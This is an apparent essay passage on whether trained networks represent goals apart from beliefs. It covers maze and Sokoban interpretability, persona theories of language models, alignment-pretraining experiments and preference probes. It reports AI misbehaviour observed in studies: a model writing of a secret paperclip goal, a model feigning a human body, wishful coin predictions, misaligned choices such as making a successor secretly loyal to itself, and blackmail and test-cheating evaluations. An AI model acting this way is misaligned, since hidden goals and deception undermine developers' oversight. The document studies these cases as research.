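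In the best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value in one of the eleven channels. This was often enough to make the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. But the mouse sometimes ignored the chosen spot, and it was harder to send it to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

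### A false belief or a new desire?

In a forum post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers described their edits as changes to the network's "runtime goals", made through a "motivational API". An API is a set of controls that one program offers to others. If they were right, they had changed an ordinary trained network's goal without changing the rest of it, which would be something like runtime orthogonality.

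However, the eleven channels encode the cheese's location, which is a fact about the maze. If somebody falsely tells the woman who wants cough medicine that the pharmacy has moved across town, she will walk across town, but she will still want cough medicine. Editing the activation may likewise have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was without changing its desire for cheese.

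Several of Mini and colleagues' results fit this reading better. They calculated a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined closely, it behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the maze. They concluded that the subtraction probably stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular location.

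The vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. If the vector encoded a desire for cheese, subtracting it should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector had no effect, which would be surprising if it strengthened a desire, but not if it repeated information the network already had. And when the network was made to respond as if there were cheese far from the top-right corner, the mouse often ignored it, as it often ignores real cheese there.

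A second vector looks more like a desire. Mini and colleagues changed a maze so that the mouse could get further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the changed one. Adding the resulting vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and they suggest that the vector raised the priority of going there. But since the two mazes differed in how far into the corner the mouse could get, adding the vector may only have made the network treat the corner as open. Subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

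To tell belief from desire, we need a network that uses the same fact for more than one purpose. Suppose we train a new network on mazes with coloured borders. When the border is green, we reward the mouse for reaching the cheese. When the border is red, we reward the mouse for reaching an exit and penalise it for touching the cheese. We then find the activations that track the cheese and edit them to mark a square near the mouse's route. If these activations encode where the cheese is, the mouse should go to the marked square when the border is green and avoid it when the border is red. If they encode where to go, the mouse should go to the marked square in both cases.

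The same network would also let us see what a change of desire looks like. Some of its activations would have to depend on the colour of the border. If we copied those from a green maze into a red one, and the mouse began to seek the cheese wherever we put it, we would have changed what the network pursues without changing where it takes things to be. A sceptic could say that we had only given it a false belief about the border, which would be a fair objection if the network wanted reward and used the border to find out how to get it. But if it has no further aim, the state set by the border is the most basic thing that decides whether it approaches cheese, and it is reasonable to call that state a desire.

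This experiment wouldn't settle what the activations in the original network mean. That network uses the position of the cheese only to decide whether and how to go there, so "the cheese is over there" and "go over there" may be two descriptions of the same state. If so, the maze network has something like a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire. It would have one because its task is so simple, not because networks can't have separate beliefs and desires.

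### Plans in a network without a built-in world model

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push against a wall can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays Sokoban about as well as agents like MuZero, though it is model-free, meaning that they gave it no explicit world model. The network has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move. It also keeps some of its activations from one move to the next, so it can keep working on a problem.

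Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design and found plans inside it. They used one probe to predict in which direction, if any, the network would next push a box off each square, and another to predict from which direction the player would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the level. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The plans improved when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level.

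They then edited the plans in levels built with a short route and a long one. They added vectors from the probes to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. Edits to the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of levels where the choice was about its own path, and worked in 80.6% of levels where the choice was about a box's path. Random vectors of about the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

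These edits changed the network's plans but left its goal alone. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the network went on to solve the level. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues made similar edits to another network of the same design. When they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually came up with a better one and followed it. Similarly, a driver who meets a road closure takes the diversion but still wants to get home.

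The 2024 study also looked for representations in the activations that seem closer to a goal. A probe that predicted which target the network would fill next scored 54.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 86.4 for the probe that predicted box movements. Edits based on the next-target probe had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time, compared with 49.3% for edits based on the box probe. The researchers also did not find any representation of how good each plan was. So they could read and change what the network was going to do, but found much less that looked like a reason for its actions.

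### What makes the plans lead to the targets

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2024 network and worked out much of how it plans. They could read its plans without probes. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 are what they call path channels. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it to the right.

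To test this, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The plans come from kernels, which are small grids of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position. Some kernels respond to the boxes, the player and the targets, and start short pieces of path next to them. Others extend these pieces one square at a time. A kernel for the "right" channel copies activation from each square to the square on its right, which is where a box ends up if the player pushes it right. A matching kernel extends paths backwards from the targets. These kernels therefore contain part of a transition model, which is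 information about where each move leads.

If a path runs into a wall, the network puts negative activation there, and the same kernels pass it back along the path and erase the last few steps. If there are two possible paths for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Eight other channels mostly mark where the targets are, and their signals help stop a path from continuing past its target. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the same kinds of kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights.

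This network's goal can be roughly located in its weights. In every level, the network builds paths back from the targets and joins them to the boxes. This tendency is in the weights, where the kernels that start paths at targets sit beside the kernels that encode where pushes lead. The positions of the targets are facts about each level, held in the activations, and the target channels behave as beliefs should. Altering those channels so that a target appeared one square further left would probably give the network a false belief, as in the maze.

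It makes sense for the goal to be in the weights, because the network has had the same goal in every level it has played. It doesn't need an activation that represents "the boxes should be on the targets", just as a thermostat fixed at 70 degrees doesn't need a dial. A probe detects something by finding activations that vary with it, so it can't detect a goal that never varies.

Whether such a tendency is a desire depends on the theory of desire. According to a dispositional theory, it probably is, because the network reliably acts in ways that would put the boxes on the targets if its picture of the level were correct. A representationalist would require an internal item that represents boxes on targets and drives the network to put them there, and nobody has clearly found one. In this respect, the network resembles McCarthy's one-rule program, which eats when its stomach is empty without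 storing a wish to eat. But the Sokoban network is much more flexible because it can find a new route when the old one fails.

### How far the goal and the knowledge come apart

In a level where a path had to turn back from a wall, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative activation at the wall to a positive one. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. It still planned to reach the target, but was wrong about how a box could get there. This is some evidence that an intervention can change the network's beliefs while keeping its goal, which is one half of the intervention test.

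For the other half, a researcher would have to change the network's goal while keeping its knowledge. She could try altering the kernels that respond to targets so that paths start from the squares along the left-hand wall instead. If the network then pushed the boxes to that wall and still found its way around obstacles, she would have replaced its goal without damaging its transition model. She would probably have to change several places in the network, because signals about the targets also determine where paths stop. This would still be very different from the Q-table, where a new goal means changing most of the entries.

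The separation is only partial, however, because some of the network's preferences are in the same kernels as its knowledge. The kernels that extend a path in a straight line have larger weights than the ones that make it turn, so the network prefers to keep going straight. The same weights encode where a push leads and make the network favor some pushes over others.

The network's preference for short routes has a similar origin. Although each step in training reduced its reward by 0.1, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. Short routes usually win because the network extends every path at about the same speed, so it completes the short ones first. To test this, they gave the network a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and filled in all but the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer route. When they left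 three squares of the long route and two of the short one unfilled, it chose the short one. So although the network acts as if it wants short routes, it favours whichever route it can complete soonest in its own calculations.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the activations in the path channels to the values in a Q-table. Targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the network chooses the path with the strongest activation. But it computes these values anew for each level, so it can cope when the targets move. Taufeeque and colleagues think this makes the network the first known example of a kind of agent that AI safety researchers had predicted, one that learns in training to pursue a goal by its own internal planning. The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network doesn't compare whole plans and pick the best, so the claim partly depends on how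 much comparison is needed for something to count as planning towards a goal.

If the comparison with a Q-table is right, the path channels fail the test of read-out. A low activation for pushing a box to the right could mean that a wall is in the way, or that the push is possible but another route is better. The network that turned each bet into probability times value mixed facts and preferences in the same way, and this is an example on a smaller scale. But here the separate ingredients are still available elsewhere, because the wall is in the network's input and other channels mark the targets. Facts and preferences start out separate and merge as the network gets closer to choosing a move. Any agent has to combine them somewhere for its beliefs to affect how it acts on its desires.

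It is unclear how far this applies to other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one design and one game, and their account leaves some things unexplained, such as when the network switches from one box to another. Sokoban also suits a network that spreads activation across a grid, because the game's rules are the same on every square, and a network that writes essays may not work in such a simple way.

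### Can a probe read the goal off the weights?

If a network's goals are in its weights, a probe trained on those weights might be able to find them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tried this with up to 1,000 very simple, linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two classes, but the points came from a different distribution in each task. They then trained a probe on the raw weights of some of the networks and tested whether it could tell which task the others had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, the probe did no better than chance, and neither did a non-linear one.

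Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the probes may have been the wrong kind, but they think the deeper reason is that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal produces no distinctive pattern in the weights. Similarly, Networks A and B from 1990 agreed about dogs and cats but had quite different weights.

A simple example shows how a probe could miss a goal that is in the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a, multiplies the result by a weight b, and outputs "yes" if the answer is positive. A network that has learned to output "yes" for positive numbers might have the weights 2 and 3, or −2 and −3. One that has learned to output "yes" for negative numbers might have 2 and −3, or −2 and 3. We can't tell which task a network has learned from either weight alone, and no weighted sum of the two separates the four cases by task. A linear probe would therefore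 fail, but we could identify the task by multiplying the weights together, or by giving the network the number 1 and checking its output.

So when a probe fails, the goal may still be in the weights in a form that the probe can't use. In this example, a non-linear probe could learn to multiply the weights, but that would be much harder in a network with thousands of them. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can't expect to read a network's goal by feeding its raw weights to a standard probe. It is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points, a task that required no actions, world model or plans.

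The Sokoban work suggests that researchers do better if they first find out what a network's parts do. The path channels are in different places in each of the five networks, so a position-by-position comparison of the networks' weights would probably find little in common. Taufeeque and colleagues first labelled the channels by checking which future moves their activations predicted. They then knew which weights to compare, and found similar kernels in all five networks. This took a lot of work for a network with 1.29 million weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times as many.

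Activations may be a better place to look when an agent's goal varies, because the agent then has to keep track of its current goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language model that was moving through a grid towards a goal square. The probes found a rough map in its activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves mostly fitted the map. After the model had reasoned about what to do, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. This is a success for read-out, but the position of the goal square, like that of the cheese, is a fact about the grid. Finding it in the activations doesn't show which part of the model makes it try to get there.

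Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is always a fact about what an agent's goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. They also cite a study in which cells in mouse brains tracked how far the animals had got through a task, which they read as showing that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that researchers should watch how agents behave in realistic simulations instead.

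The Sokoban network supports the point that an agent can pursue a goal without explicitly representing it, but we can still investigate such goals by experiment. We can replace the cheese with a yellow ball and see whether the mouse still comes, and we can change the kernels that start paths at the targets and see what happens. These experiments won't answer every question about what a network wants, such as which of two kinds of cheese it would prefer if it had never encountered either. But they can show what would happen in the cases we care about, and they can find tendencies that a simulation might miss because the right situation never came up.

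## Why might learning from human text tie values to beliefs?

The maze and Sokoban networks learned from rewards alone. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, before any training with rewards, and the people who wrote it had opinions about what is true and what matters. If writers who hold certain beliefs also tend to hold certain values, the model may learn to associate those beliefs with those values.

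### Guessing who is writing

During pretraining, a model can predict a text better if it can infer what sort of person wrote it. Suppose it is predicting a post on a gardening forum. The writer has just claimed that weedkiller stays in the soil for years, and she is about to say whether she would rather have hedgehogs or a perfect lawn. Her belief doesn't settle which is worth more, but it is a clue to what she will say.

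Suppose that half of the 100 gardeners on the forum believe that weedkiller lingers, and half care more about wildlife than about their lawns. Of the 100, 40 hold both opinions, 40 hold neither, 10 hold only the first, and 10 hold only the second. If the opinions were unrelated, only about 25 would hold both. Once the author says that weedkiller lingers, the probability that she puts wildlife first rises from 50% to 80%, because 40 of the 50 gardeners who believe this do.

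Her spelling and her knowledge of Latin plant names are clues too. Ten yes-or-no traits can combine in 1,024 ways, but if most gardeners resemble one of a few types, a model can predict them fairly well by representing those types. Each type is a simple persona, a character with its own opinions and preferences whose voice the model writes in. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as whatever stays the same across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to her friends still has one persona if her values are consistent.

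However, a model that relies too much on types will make mistakes. Ten of our gardeners believe that weedkiller lingers but care more about their lawns. If the model can't represent that combination, it will predict their posts badly. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning the exceptions as well as the correlation, and a large model can learn many of them. So a correlation between beliefs and values in text doesn't show that a model is unable to keep them separate.

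### From predictor to assistant

*Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022), popularized the idea that language models work by simulating characters. It argued that models like GPT don't seem to have goals of their own across everything they write, but that a suitable prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways. For example, if a prompt describes a chess grandmaster desperate to win, the model will continue with moves aimed at winning, but if it describes a grandfather letting a child win, the model will continue with plausible ways to lose.

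In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use this idea to explain AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They imagine a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the job himself. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. Pretraining on millions of texts teaches the model to represent many such characters, including fictional robots and real chatbots.

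Nearly all post-training examples are dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. On this account, each example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If the Assistant admits a mistake, the model will treat the Assistant as more like characters who admit mistakes, and may also give it other traits those characters tend to have. Post-training would then select and adjust a character that already has values, rather than add goals to a system that has none.

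Marks and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German, but not on any examples of its answers. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. In another, training a model to use archaic names for birds also changed its answer to a factual question. The model answered that the United States has 38 states, presumably because people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century.

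Assistants also sometimes behave like characters nobody meant to train. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded either reply, but the first is typical of humans and the second of AIs in stories.

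*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, extracted early in a model's pretraining, could still steer the model after all of its post-training. This suggests that post-training uses representations of character that the model already has.

The account is hard to test, though. When an assistant makes an inhuman mistake, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying and failing to portray a human-like character. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and inhuman behaviour doesn't count against it, we can't learn much about whether the account is true from behaviour alone. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

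### Bundles or settings

Suppose the account is broadly right. It could still mean two quite different things for the Humean picture.

On the first reading, values come bundled with a human-like view of the world. Developers who train an assistant to be kind are choosing among characters from human writing, and most kind characters share many other opinions. Some combinations that the orthogonality thesis allows would then be unlikely to arise, because few texts contain characters who have them. This wouldn't rule out every strange goal, since people have written so much about paperclip maximisers that a language model can easily voice one.

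On the second reading, a model that can voice any character represents all of their values as knowledge about people. To write a convincing swindler, it must represent what swindlers want, but an honest novelist also knows this without wanting the same things. Something else has to determine which character's values guide the output, and it may be as small as one line in a prompt. This is close to Hume's picture, because the same knowledge would serve any character equally well and a small, separate setting would determine what the system pursues.

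But the setting may select beliefs as well as values. A model will write that the earth is flat when it plays a flat-earther and round when it plays an astronomer, so a character's beliefs can differ from the information the model has learned. For the character's beliefs and values to be separable, the model would need a separate setting for each, so that someone could change what the character wants without changing what it thinks is true. To test this, we could ask a model to write a long text as a gardener who puts wildlife first but thinks weedkiller is harmless, and see whether her opinions drift towards a more usual combination.

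If values come bundled with beliefs, training a model on a value should also change some of its unrelated factual answers, and values should be hard to replace after pretraining. If values depend on a small setting, a little training should replace them and leave the model's knowledge intact. In that case, different characters should also share some of the machinery for preferring one thing to another. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found some sharing, even between a helpful assistant and an evil character.

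An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it tended to favour the result that led to its preferred task. The pretrained model it came from usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

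This looks like wishful thinking. A researcher who used the model's probability for "heads" to measure its belief about the coin would also be measuring its preferences, so this read-out entangles beliefs and desires. But the model may not have a false belief about coins. Post-training may have made it less likely to write text that leads to harm, whoever is supposed to be speaking. If it still gave a probability of one half when asked directly about a fair coin, its belief would be intact, and the researcher would only have picked a bad way to measure it.

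### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most direct way to test where an assistant's values come from is to change the text and pretrain the model again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI to find out whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so many stories and articles about AIs that behave badly.

The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic text, which made up about 1% of the total. The synthetic text described AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model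 and well for the other. It took forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what an AI's developers would want. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The researchers had generated synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions they based on articles and podcasts, but not for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

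The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The models in the last two rows were trained on the synthetic text only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, with at most a tenth as much of it.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
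| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the difference between 45% and 51% may only mean that neither model leaned much either way. The effect of the good AIs is far too large to explain that way, and it extended to questions with no matching documents.

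Post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies, reduced the differences without removing them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given documents about good AIs throughout. Surprisingly, the model given documents about bad AIs throughout behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, and such documents did lasting damage only when they came late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

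The synthetic documents changed what the models chose by describing how AIs behave, which is a matter of fact. A Humean can reply that, as with Hume's fruit, only a belief changed, so this need not show that a belief can motivate by itself. The model may have a fixed tendency to write what an AI assistant would write, and the documents changed its beliefs about what AI assistants are like. That tendency, like the Sokoban network's goal, would be hard to find with a probe, and anyone looking for the assistant's values would find them among the model's beliefs about AIs.

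Two results fit the idea of a small setting. Scores on five standard personality traits hardly differed between the models, so the documents seem to have changed certain choices without giving the models a whole new character. Half a billion synthetic tokens added late also worked nearly as well, when measured after post-training, as text spread over the whole of pretraining. General ability fell by only two to four percentage points. But Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their questions were much simpler than the situations in which people use AI assistants.

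### Does the effect last?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the AI company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of an ordinary pretrained model on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs and another on the same number about bad AIs. They then gave both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, much of it reinforcement learning. None of the copies had any safety training.

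On the original questions, the copies came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. The copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad AIs did about equally well in five of seven tests of behavior in conversation. The good-AI copy did better in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, and the bad-AI copy did better in a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy in all seven tests. In tests where the model acted as an agent, for example by writing code for a task it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

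The documents may have taught the model how to answer a certain kind of question rather than given it a new character. A new character should also have appeared in conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, whether the AIs in it behave well or badly, may make the subject more salient to the model. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that adding them earlier might have worked better.

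The timing does seem to matter. Minder and colleagues pretrained models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens and added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents. Another AI model wrote the comments, judging each document by a written list of principles. One version was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage, but both were trained on the same text in total. Both then received the same post-training on example conversations.

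In moral dilemmas that the comments hadn't covered, the early version ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The late version ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without comments. The early version also chose fewer risky actions than the late version. The gap was 19 percentage points, up from about four in a smaller experiment with less pretraining. However, late comments were at least as good at making a model refuse harmful requests from users who tried to trick it.

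These results are hard to reconcile with the success of late training in *Alignment Pretraining*. Perhaps late text can teach a model how to respond to familiar situations, such as harmful requests, while its priorities in unfamiliar situations depend more on what it learned early. But the two studies also used different kinds of text and different tests, so this is only a guess.

The importance of early training supports the first reading, on which values are hard to replace after pretraining. But in the same experiment, as a Humean would expect, the early version and the ordinary model had different priorities even though they learned from largely the same documents and had similar general abilities. This is some evidence that values and knowledge can be separated in training if the developer can start from scratch, although tests of general ability are a crude measure of what a model believes.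 The benefits also shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character in the comments. So the character could be present in the pretrained model without guiding the assistant unless post-training selected it.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining rewards a model for writing what a person would write, while reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding rewards it for getting the right answer, whether or not a person would have used the same method. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning without human examples, so this kind of training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters. They expect that much more of it could weaken the persona account, but they hadn't noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training.

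They also describe how a goal could arise outside any character. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, the model might learn to switch to whichever character a user finds most engaging, even if none of the characters wants to prolong the conversation. The goal would then be in the switching mechanism, separate from anything the characters believe. Such a system would be closer to Hume's picture than an assistant whose goals all come from one persona.

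Several measurements from 2026 suggest that post-training makes models less like the people they learned from. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched human behaviour less well than the pretrained models they came from, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but the gap grew across successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, even as the pretrained models became more human-like. The study covers many kinds of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the change comes from reinforcement learning.

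*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better. It tested models on mathematical problems while prompting them to be, say, a mathematician, a carpenter or a child in kindergarten. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers were less sensitive to the choice of character than models trained to imitate examples. So this training seems to make what a model can do depend less on the character it plays. That doesn't show that the character's values have become separate from its beliefs, because the model may just be following the role less closely.

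In OpenAI's experiment, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour in conversations and agent tasks more than either set of documents did. As this training continued, scores improved on every conversation test except the one about blackmail, though the training tasks had nothing to do with ethics. The training may have favoured a careful and conscientious character, as the persona account might predict, or a more capable model may be better at working out what a test is meant to measure.

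Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to erase the characters, since the directions in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* still worked after a stage of it. But none of these studies directly measures the tie between values and beliefs. To do that, researchers would have to change the same belief in a model before and after reinforcement learning and see whether values that don't depend on that belief shift less the second time.

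## Do language models represent what they prefer apart from what they take to be true?

A language model could learn its values and beliefs from the same text and still represent them separately. To check, researchers have recorded models' choices and trained probes to predict them.

### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer, and allowed them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 events included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders to calculate how often a model chose one event over the other.

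They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an event x varies from one question to the next around an average μ(x), with a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that a parrot's average utility is 1 higher than a bicycle's, a bicycle's is 1 higher than a pencil's, and all three have a variance of 1/2. The model should choose the parrot over the bicycle 84% of the time, the bicycle over the pencil 84% of the time, and the parrot over the pencil 98% of the time. If it usually chose the pencil over the parrot instead, no utilities would fit all three choices. A good fit therefore shows that a model's choices are consistent.

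Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of events formed a cycle like the one with the pencil. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 roughly matched the average utility of the individual candidates winning. To value that event correctly, a model has to combine how likely each candidate is to win with how much it favours each one.

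The main reason to doubt these choices is that they can depend on which option comes first. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whatever A was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each option half the time, and therefore as indifferent. They think this is correct, because a model that has to pick something may default to one letter when it is indifferent. They also found that order effects become rarer in larger models.

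This is a good reply when order alone determines the answer, but in many cases both order and preference could play a part. Suppose a model picks the parrot 100% of the time when it is listed first and 20% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for the parrot, although order affects the answer far more than that preference does.

Consistent choices also might not express desires. A model could have a consistent opinion about which events are good and report it whenever anyone asks what it prefers. The utilities would fit its answers equally well whether or not it would do anything to bring those events about. In one test, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but the test only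 measured what they said they would do.

Another problem is that when a choice depends on uncertain facts, different beliefs and desires can lead to the same decision, as they did with Ann and Ben's umbrellas. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking a model for its probabilities separately from its choices. They then fit the preferences that best explain the choices, given those probabilities. This is sensible as long as the model's preferences don't affect the probabilities it states. They sometimes can, as in the story where Claude predicted that a coin would land on the side that led to a pleasant task.

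A single model can also produce very different utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship.) So it is unclear whose preferences a probe would find.

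### A preference vector

Gilg and colleagues studied choices closer to action by asking Google's Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B which of two tasks they would complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday chatbot requests, mathematics competition problems and requests for help with crimes. For each model, they fitted a utility to each task.

They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict these utilities. The probe uses the activations at the marker that ends the user's message, after the model has read the task but before it begins to answer. Its weights define a direction in activation space, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

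On tasks outside the training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers held out each topic in turn from the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on the output of a separate network that encodes the content of a text. This probe did worse, so the preference vector probably captures more than what each task is about.

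Gilg and colleagues then used the vector to steer Gemma. While Gemma was reading a pair of tasks, they added the vector to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting they report, the added vector was about 6% as large as a typical set of activations. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 when they subtracted the vector from it to about 0.99 when they added it. Steering with a random vector of the same size had no effect.

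Steering only one of the tasks had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could reliably make Gemma avoid it, but adding the vector gave only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, so adding the vector can't raise their value much further.

The method failed on Qwen. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only about 0.06, even though the probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma. The preference vector therefore predicts Qwen's choices well, but there is little evidence that Qwen uses it to choose. Qwen sends different inputs through different parts of the network, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector.

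Even in Gemma, the vector is only one influence on choice. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the activations, the model made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Gemma must have other ways to represent which task it prefers, or to get from its representation of the tasks to a choice, so a developer could not remove its preferences by deleting this direction.

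### Preferring a task or describing it?

The maze network's "motivational API" mostly gave the mouse false beliefs about cheese. The preference vector might also change Gemma's beliefs rather than its preferences. If the vector represented how harmless a task is, for example, adding it to a dangerous task might lead Gemma to choose that task in the mistaken belief that it's harmless.

To rule this out, we need a model that keeps the same facts but wants something different, like the imaginary mouse that seeks cheese in mazes with a green border and avoids it in mazes with a red one. A persona can change what a model wants, as the border does for the mouse. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and wrote a response carrying out each task,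 as if the model had given it. They then read the probe's score at the end of each response.

With no persona prompt, Gemma used its normal voice, the Assistant, and harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. When Gemma played Kross, they scored 1.15 points higher. The probe on the separate text-encoding network scored harmful tasks lower in both cases, by 3.23 points under the Assistant and 1.01 points under Kross. So the change of sign in Gemma probably isn't just a response to the wording of the prompt.

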